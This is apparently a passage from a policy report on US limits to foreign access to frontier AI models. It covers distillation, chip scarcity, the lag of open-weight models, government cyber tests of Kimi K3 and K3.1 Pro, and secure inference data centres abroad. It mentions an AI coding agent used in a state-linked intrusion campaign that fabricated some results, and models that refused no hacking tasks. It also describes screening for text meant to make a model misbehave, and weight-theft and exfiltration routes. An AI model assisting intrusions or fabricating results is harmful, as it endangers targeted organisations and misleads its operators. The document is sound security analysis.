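Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates, which is a reason for caution. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June and was then unavailable until 1 July, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 that same month. If the accusation is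 correct, Moonshot must have collected the data very quickly.

Developers have reason to prevent distillation even if it explains only part of China's progress. Leicht argues that a developer will struggle to earn back its research costs if a rival can distil each new model within six months. Chinese companies can buy access through accounts and resellers outside China, so a developer that wants to stop them has to check customers in countries such as Kenya and Brazil too.

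Anthropic and OpenAI both announced tighter access rules for November 2026. Since 12 November, Anthropic has barred people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, and companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those regions, according to *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). A Malaysian manufacturer with a Chinese parent company could therefore lose access. OpenAI was due to start screening outside services that give users direct access to its models on 20 November, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). A startup in a third country that resells such access now needs OpenAI's approval.

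Anthropic also asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations (*Identity verification on Claude*). In June a company spokesman said the checks applied only to a small group of flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). In October several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Some users who verified their identity with Chinese passports said Anthropic had closed their accounts, while others said they could still use Claude. These reports do not establish that Anthropic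 treats customers differently because of their nationality.

The three agencies also advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected distillers. An honest foreign company starting a large project could easily match that description. It would then pay for the best model and unknowingly receive worse answers. Better detection would reduce such mistakes, and Leicht reports that many employees of frontier developers think usage rules and monitoring can solve the distillation problem. Developers also fear theft of their weights, which makes them reluctant to run models in poorly secured data centres abroad.

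### Scarce chips

An AI developer has to supply chip time for every answer, whereas a software company can sell one more copy of a word processor at almost no cost. When all the developer's chips are busy, it can serve a new customer only by giving existing customers less. Leicht reports that leading developers have repeatedly run short of capacity and reduced what they offer. In spring 2026, Anthropic was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres and made a deal for some with a rival, xAI.

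Leicht points out that the newest AI models have been getting more expensive to use for years, so the successor to Mythos will cost more than Mythos does. He accepts that existing abilities become cheaper every year, and that next year a customer may be able to buy those of Mythos for very little. This helps customers who are content with last year's abilities, but not those who need to match a competitor or an attacker that has the latest model.

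Leicht concludes that a large market gives a country less bargaining power over AI than it did over software, because a developer whose chips are already in use gains little from another buyer. Entering a new market also has costs, such as adapting the product and complying with local law. He suspects that American firms may get the first claim on American models. The GAIN Act, a recent proposal, would have given American buyers a similar right of first refusal on American chips.

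The chip shortage is documented, but the claim that developers will serve foreign customers last is a forecast. A developer short of chips can raise prices or lower usage limits for everyone, and it earns as much from a Japanese bank as from an American bank paying the same price. It would have reason to put foreign customers last if they cost more to serve or if the US government demanded it. Leicht does not name any developer that has rationed service by country because it lacked chips.

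### Access as leverage

Leicht expects that once the US government has a formal role in releasing models, it will eventually use that role for other ends. He argues that the Trump administration often links unrelated issues, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence when trade talks stall. Lawyers at Jenner & Block also thought that new export restrictions on AI could strengthen Washington's hand in trade negotiations. Both are predictions about future bargaining.

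Britain's experience in autumn 2026 is the closest to a real case of access narrowing. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In late September the White House asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving the institute new models before release. The White House argued that the developers were American and that the United States should test their systems first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

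By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute concerned safety tests, not commercial use, and neither report mentions a concession that Washington wanted from Britain. But the dispute shows that a close ally can lose a privilege through an informal request to the developers, without an export order.

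Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a more permanent arrangement in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would negotiate for better versions, shorter delays and firmer guarantees, while other partners would get weaker versions under closer monitoring. The United States has sometimes sold its allies less advanced weapons than it keeps. But a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, while the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time.

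### How the pressures combine

These pressures are more serious in combination. Fear of misuse gave the US government its role in releasing models, and a later administration could use that role in a trade dispute. Concern about distillation gives developers a reason to record where their customers are based and who owns them. Combined with data on nationality, those records would also make it easier for developers to comply with another export order by cutting off only foreigners. A chip shortage would reduce the cost of complying, because developers could sell the freed capacity at home.

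Proposed US laws could make restrictions more frequent but less arbitrary. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with this issue. A third, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

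A law that let the government block a dangerous model for everyone might protect foreigners better than the present arrangement. Officials would have less reason to use export law and single out users by nationality. American customers would lose the model too and would press for its return. Court review would also force the government to give reasons. But a foreign hospital would still depend on the developer to sue.

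Foreign governments have an interest in whether rules slow the development of frontier models or only delay their public release. If development slowed, countries that rely on older or open-weight models would fall behind less quickly. But if only public release were delayed, American agencies and selected partners could use a finished model for months while everyone else waited.

### Why access may stay open

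American AI companies need foreign customers to grow. They attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review, while the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google are worth at most $200 million each. A developer therefore has much more to lose from closed foreign markets than it can earn as a military supplier. The incentive to sell abroad is weaker while chips are scarce, but it should recover as new data centres open and developers need customers to use the added capacity.

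Competition also gives foreign customers some protection. A company in Germany that dislikes Anthropic's prices or identity checks can try OpenAI, Google or Meta. That limits how far any one developer can raise prices, but it would not help if the Commerce Department sent all of them the same letter restricting foreign access.

The quick reversals in June and October suggest that Washington finds it hard to keep allies cut off. But the June case is weaker evidence than it seems, because that order also cut Americans off from Fable 5. An order that affected only foreigners could last longer.

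Cutting off allies also contradicts the administration's policy of spreading American AI abroad. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) compares the June order to Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, which became public while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The leaks led European governments to look for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on data transfers to the US. After the June order, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, spoke of "another wake-up call" for Europe. But more than a decade after Snowden, Europeans still depend heavily on American cloud companies, so Washington may doubt that angry allies will stop using American technology.

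*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, warns that US limits on releases and exports could push foreign customers to Chinese companies. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese open-weight models. All three did so to save money, so their choices show that switching is practical, but not that the June order caused it.

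The threat of switching to Chinese models protects a country's access to ordinary American models better than its access to the best ones. If Washington restricts a model that many Chinese products can match, American companies lose sales and the United States gains little security. For the most capable American models, foreign customers have no equal substitute, and the security case for restrictions is also strongest. Chicago Policy Review therefore expects broad access to less advanced models and selective access to the most capable ones. Most third countries would then keep a good service but get each new generation of models late or in a weaker version.

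## What it costs a country to run AI that is months behind

How much a country loses by getting new models late depends on the length of the delay and what people there use the models for. A translation agency in Lisbon loses little by working with last summer's model, but a bank's security team could lose much more if the people attacking its network have a newer one. The choice of remedy depends on whether a country needs the best models or only good ones, because anyone can download a good model but few countries have a realistic way to get access to the best.

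The lag is the time between an ability appearing in the world's best model and in the best model a country can count on. If a country had lost American services, the model it could count on would usually be an open-weight one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

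The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, so a country that relied on it alone would have been more than six months behind by early November.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A government that refuses to run Chinese models therefore accepts a lag of about six months instead of three.

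Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capability index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June, matched a six-month-old American model overall. In April, CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

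These figures differ partly because some describe one model on one day and others an average over many months. The lag also depends heavily on whether the tests are public, because developers can study public tests and train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public scores may therefore make open models look better than they are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise suggests in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can seem strong but sometimes generalise less well. Anthropic sells closed models, which gives Clark a commercial interest, but the larger lag on private tests is consistent with his view.

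The gap can also be larger on long tasks than on short ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports tests of both. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks testing particular hacking skills, but on a simulated attack that required planning over many steps, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In July it estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

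All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to customers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A country with full commercial access could therefore still be behind the laboratories' own staff, and a country using open models would be further behind them than any of these estimates indicates.

### What a lag means in task length

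METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model usually works much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

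This gives a way to convert a lag into a difference in ability. The best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so in L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6), which is about 2.2 for a lag of four months. The table applies the formula to a best model with a horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR reported for a public model in November.

| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months | Horizon of the older model | Factor if they double every 5.5 months |
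|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 2.1 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 4.5 |

The last column uses a slower doubling time for closed models, which comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and is based on earlier METR data. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, which is a factor of 1.74 at its rate. At METR's newer rate, that lag would be a factor of 2.3. When the best models improve faster, the same lag in months is a larger gap in ability.

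The growth factors are more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

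A factor of 3.2 does not mean that the newer model is worth 3.2 times as much. How hard it is to achieve a given multiple also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

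The economic value also depends on which tasks people need done. A model with a horizon of 8.5 hours and one with a horizon of 27 hours can probably both draft a doctor's letter that takes ten minutes to write. A six-month lag matters most for jobs between those two lengths, and users can often split such a job into shorter pieces and check each one. Some employers need a success rate far above 50%, which shortens the tasks they can give either model.

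Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If ability at real work is growing more slowly than METR's trend, an employer loses less from a few months' lag than the table suggests.

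### How well open models attack computer systems

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to reach a series of milestones, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and an average of 76 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe milestone on any flaw, while the best closed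 models reached it on an average of 20.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

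An attacker can make up for some of this difference by trying repeatedly. If each attempt by Kimi K3 has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A single attempt by one of the strongest closed models has about the same chance. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

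But one success is too few to establish the real success rate, and on a real network each of the nine failures would give defenders a chance to notice the attack. Repeated attempts also don't help with a step the model never completes, and Kimi K3 never completed the most severe step on ExploitBench.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was designed with a route through it and had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers gave the models initial access, so the result does not show whether Kimi K3 could have broken in from outside.

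The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to see how much the models could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a foreign security team that is not one of Anthropic's selected partners might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that blocks its requests.

UK AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and published its results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). UK AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's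 *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* (2026). That difference could easily be chance. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot published the model's weights just under five months after the restricted release of Mythos 5, so most foreign organisations could download a model with comparable hacking abilities even though they never had access to Mythos 5. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

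### Cyber defence

In these few months, a country whose security teams have the best closed models can find and repair flaws before criminals can download a model that exploits them. Without early access, a country gets the new abilities on the same day as the criminals. This supports Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence.

Attackers are already using AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The model also made up some results, which the human operators had to check, and only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

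Attackers can also do damage with models that are months behind the best. Browser developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An organisation that takes weeks to install updates is exposed to this kind of attack whether or not it has the newest model.

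Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic failings still cause most successful intrusions. The campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found in March that AI-run attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect. The two researchers suggest the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a hospital with a long list of known flaws gains little from a model that finds more, and would do better to hire people to install the fixes.

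Few organisations therefore need the very best model themselves. The need is strongest for national cyber agencies, companies whose software runs in thousands of organisations, and power grid operators and banks that maintain their own code. They need access early, because it is less valuable once attackers can download a similar model. Most other organisations benefit indirectly when their software suppliers have access.

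### Research

In AI research, a small lag could grow. METR studied progress at Anthropic and found that abilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. If that is right, the developers with the best models can build better ones sooner. At twice the old speed, a four-month lag covers as much progress as an eight-month lag once did. A third country's own AI developers would be affected most, because they compete directly with laboratories that use unreleased models.

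The estimate is very uncertain, and METR published the study with heavy redactions. METR's November tests also suggest that models still lack some of the judgement research requires. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A country with good scientists therefore still has judgement that access to a better model can't replace.

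In other sciences, the harm from lagging depends on whether being first matters. A Korean laboratory racing an American one for a drug patent could lose the patent by being three months late, while a university group studying a disease can build on the American results once they are out. The lag matters more for hard calculations and long programming projects than for routine literature searches, because hard calculations and long projects are closer to the limit of what models can do.

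### Public services

Most of the work that a hospital, school or tax office might give to AI consists of short, repetitive tasks, few of which need a model with a horizon of more than eight hours. Long documents are an exception. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a million-token text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent, while the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 per cent. Newer open models may do better, but a hospital that wants to search decades of patient records should test a model on long documents before relying on it.

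Public bodies also tend to adopt new systems slowly, which can cause a much longer delay than the lag between models. If a hospital takes two years to approve and install an AI system, and uses a model four months behind the best, its patients benefit from new AI capabilities 28 months late. Using the newest model would cut the delay to 24 months, while halving the time for approval and installation would cut it to 16. Replacing the model in a working system should be quicker, so the lag matters more once the hospital has finished the first installation.

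Users such as hospitals may value reliability more than a small gain in ability. A hospital's admissions system is probably better built on a slightly weaker open-weight model that stays available than on a closed one that could disappear within 90 minutes.

### Ordinary business

One argument that most companies need only a good model, not the best one, is that a model their competitors can also rent gives them no lasting advantage. If a German machine-tool maker and its competitors all rent the same model, each becomes more productive. But competitors can't rent the company's factories, its records of how its machines perform or the engineers who understand them. A country with many such companies could gain a lot from AI without making or controlling the best model.

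Survey evidence gives this argument some support. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, 17 per cent named inadequate model performance as a problem. More named the cost of computing (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent). The survey covered problems rather than profits, so it doesn't measure how much money a better model would have made for the developers' companies.

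Waiting also saves money. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for using a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by half every seven or eight months. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive business automation. A company that sorts a million invoices a month has little reason to pay for the newest model if last year's makes few mistakes.

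The argument is weaker where the model does most of what the customer is paying for, as it might in software consulting or legal drafting. In one comparison of professional work, expert graders' ratings put Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, according to Mozilla. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63 of 100 direct comparisons. A client might not notice the difference in a single contract, but losing 63 of every 100 bids to a rival would noticeably reduce a consultancy's revenue. Interconnects, whose writer still pays for the most capable model despite open models' progress, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

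A company can limit its dependence on a frontier service by sending it only difficult requests and using an open model for routine ones. Most of its work could then continue if it lost the service. The damage would depend largely on who else had lost access. American firms also lost Fable 5 in June, but a restriction that applied only to foreigners would leave a Canadian consultancy bidding against American rivals that still had the better model.

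## High-security data centres for hosting American models abroad

The organisations that most need the newest models, such as national cyber agencies and power grid operators, are also among those that would be harmed most by suddenly losing them. Running the model in their own country is one way to make their access more secure. The American developer would place a copy of the model's weights in a data centre there, and local users would send their requests to it instead of to one in Virginia.

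The main obstacle is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model permanently, so a developer will hesitate to send them to a poorly protected building abroad. The host country therefore offers a building secure enough to address that concern. Leicht recommends such sites only for applications that matter to national security, backed by contracts with the developers. He expects countries to import most of their AI in more ordinary ways, because preparing a whole economy for a complete cut-off would bankrupt a country in peacetime.

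American companies already run AI services from ordinary data centres in many countries, so they do not demand exceptional security for every model. A high-security data centre would matter most for a model whose theft would do unusual damage, such as Mythos 5.

### Threats to weights held abroad

The research institute RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers should worry about the weights in particular because they contain the benefit of all the computing power, data and technical improvements that went into training a frontier model, which are enormous. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

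RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Nevo reproduces the list in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

Outside hackers can exploit software flaws from anywhere, so they threaten a site in Lisbon much as they threaten one in Virginia. Insiders are a bigger concern abroad than in the United States. A rival state could bribe or blackmail a site's technicians and guards, or get its own agents hired. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* lists local employees, data-centre operators and state actors as additional threats when American cloud firms run sites in partner countries.

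Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 security experts, warns of back doors in cables, cooling and power systems. It also describes side-channel attacks, in which a spy measures hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. According to the study, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks. Independent researchers struggle to check because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

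A workable site has to protect the model's weights from the host government, which is the hardest adversary to keep out because it controls the police, the electricity supply and the law that applies to the building. The government could order local staff to hand over a key, or send soldiers to seize the machines. The site also has to protect the host's requests from the developer, because the most sensitive ones would pass through machines that an American company had set up.

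### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study rates security by the strongest attacker a site could probably stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the same scale.

| Level | Strongest attacker the site should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A student trying leaked passwords |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A freelance hacker who gives up after a few weeks |
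| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | A ransomware group, or a technician who has taken a bribe |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | A spy agency that has the site on a long list of targets |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers | A spy agency that makes the site one of its main goals |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who could spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The draft standard claims only that a level 5 site could "plausibly thwart" such an attack.

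American sites have fallen well short of this. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither existing data centres nor the AI developers were secure enough to stop state attackers from stealing weights. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Both assessments are from 2025, and developers may have improved their security since.

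The security of American sites matters because, as Jang points out, weights are only as secure as the least secure site holding them. If a developer keeps the same model in ordinary American data centres, a level 5 site in Lisbon adds little risk of theft by outsiders, who would find the American sites easier to attack. The developer could still reasonably require stronger security at the foreign site, but the main reason would be distrust of the host government or local staff.

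### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed from the start to run finished models at level 5. Leaving out training makes the building much easier to secure, because training involves researchers who constantly change the software and need to move large amounts of data. Inference repeats one process of receiving a request, running the model and returning an answer.

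*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, by a RAND engineer and a consultant (Comer and Young, 2026), approaches the same problem by listing the steps a data centre has to carry out, removing every other step and feature, and setting rules for what remains. Comer and Young compare the result to a factory. They argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre can protect it only to a limited extent.

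Their choices make the centre much less convenient. It works intermittently, and users face delays. Its software is fixed, it has no ordinary network connection, and few people work on site. RAND accepts that such limits make its own design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### One request from user to model and back

Suppose an analyst at Portugal's cyber agency wants a model to look for flaws in the software that controls the electricity grid. A site that combined RAND's main elements with the more detailed controls in the draft standard might handle the request as follows.

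The request first reaches a staging area, a group of computers with no direct connection to the model. Programs there look for malicious code and for text designed to make the model misbehave, and a person reviews anything suspicious. This stops crude attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available method reliably detects such text written by a skilled attacker. Screening also delays requests, and the reviewer may see material the agency would prefer to keep secret.

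The request then crosses a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other. Malicious code that gets inside cannot send anything back through this link. But the inner machines also cannot confirm that a message arrived intact, so the sender has to add extra data for repairing errors or send everything twice.

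Next, a small program checks that the request follows a fixed format and passes it to the separate section that holds the weights. Because the sections are separate, a hacker who takes over the outer computers still has no access to the model. RAND wants formal verification of the rules for passing messages between sections, a mathematical proof that they behave as specified for every possible input. Hackers often break in by sending malformed messages that make a program do something its programmers never intended, and a proof can rule this out. The proof does not help if the specification is wrong or someone has tampered with the hardware. It also slows down changes, because engineers may have to redo it before the site can accept a new type of file.

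The model runs on machines that accept only approved software with a valid digital signature. This makes it harder for an intruder to install a copying tool, but it also slows the operators when they need to install a repair or a new feature. The model has no internet access, so it cannot look up a flaw published that morning. Each new version probably has to arrive on encrypted storage devices.

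The answer leaves through a second diode, which points outwards. Two diodes in opposite directions still form a loop, so an intruder who controlled the machines at every stage could send commands in and receive data back. The draft standard therefore also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit makes it hard to return video or other large files. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, but that makes the answers harder for the analyst to check.

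Under the draft standard, the few people who enter the rooms where the model runs pass through a chamber with interlocking doors. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. These measures make it difficult for a technician to walk out with a copy of the weights, but they may also delay repairs to failed chips.

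The draft standard is stricter than RAND's design about where users can be. It allows no connection to outside networks, and any computer that can reach protected information must be in a shielded, windowless room. The Portuguese analyst would have to go to such a room to use the model. That might be acceptable for an overnight search for flaws, but it would be a serious handicap during an attack on the grid. It would probably be impractical for a hospital to build a shielded room for every doctor who uses the model to write letters.

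### Why a slow outgoing link helps

The weights of a frontier model are far larger than its answers, so a data centre's outgoing link can be fast enough to send answers but too slow for stealing the weights to be practical. IAPS similarly notes that an employee can memorise an idea for a better algorithm but not terabytes of weights.

American developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, gives an idea of the scale. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the link gives the time needed to send the file out. The last column of the table assumes that a 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes.

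| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to send 2.8 terabytes | 500-word answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 6 hours | 3.6 billion |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days | 360 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days | 36 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 259 days | 3.6 million |

A thief could copy the whole model overnight over a link of one gigabit per second, but would need more than eight months at one megabit per second, even with the entire link and nobody noticing. A thief who hid the data in a tenth of the traffic on the slower link would need about seven years. That link could still carry millions of written answers a day, more than a cyber agency is likely to need.

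Delay protects the developer because a model loses value as it ages. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. After 259 days, a thief might therefore have a model no better than one anybody can download.

A thief who could compress each weight to half a byte would need only about 130 days, though the model might lose some quality. Thiergart and colleagues also note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave the data centre. A speed limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out of the building on a storage device, since 2.8 terabytes fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

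The bandwidth limit also does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. The Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 assembled 10,750 examples. At 500 words each, that many answers could be sent over a one-megabit-per-second link in under five minutes. A developer would have to rely on knowing who its users are, which is easier at a site that serves a few government agencies than on the open internet.

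### What exists and what is still on paper

RAND writes that builders could construct its design today with proven technologies. This claim covers only inference and accepts severe limits on use, so it need not contradict Nevo, a co-author of the 2024 study, who argued a year earlier that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND also recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping now. So the components exist, but they still need to be tested together in a real building to show that they achieve level 5.

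Nevo proposed building small American pilot sites for inference first and full-scale sites afterwards. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and, in Nevo's view, probably need government support. Nevo gives no price for the pilots. A foreign site that ran one model for a few agencies would be closer in size to a pilot, so the full-scale figure is a poor guide to what Portugal or Japan would pay.

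The timetable is also uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading developers. The task force wants level 5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and developers to be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. Its draft concentrates on buildings and hardware because these take years to prepare. IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, so a country may find it hard to convert an existing data centre.

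Chip security is the main technical gap. Some chips already support confidential computing, which keeps weights and user data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see inside that part. But the task force points out that the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise says that current protections cannot withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside, but no such device exists yet.

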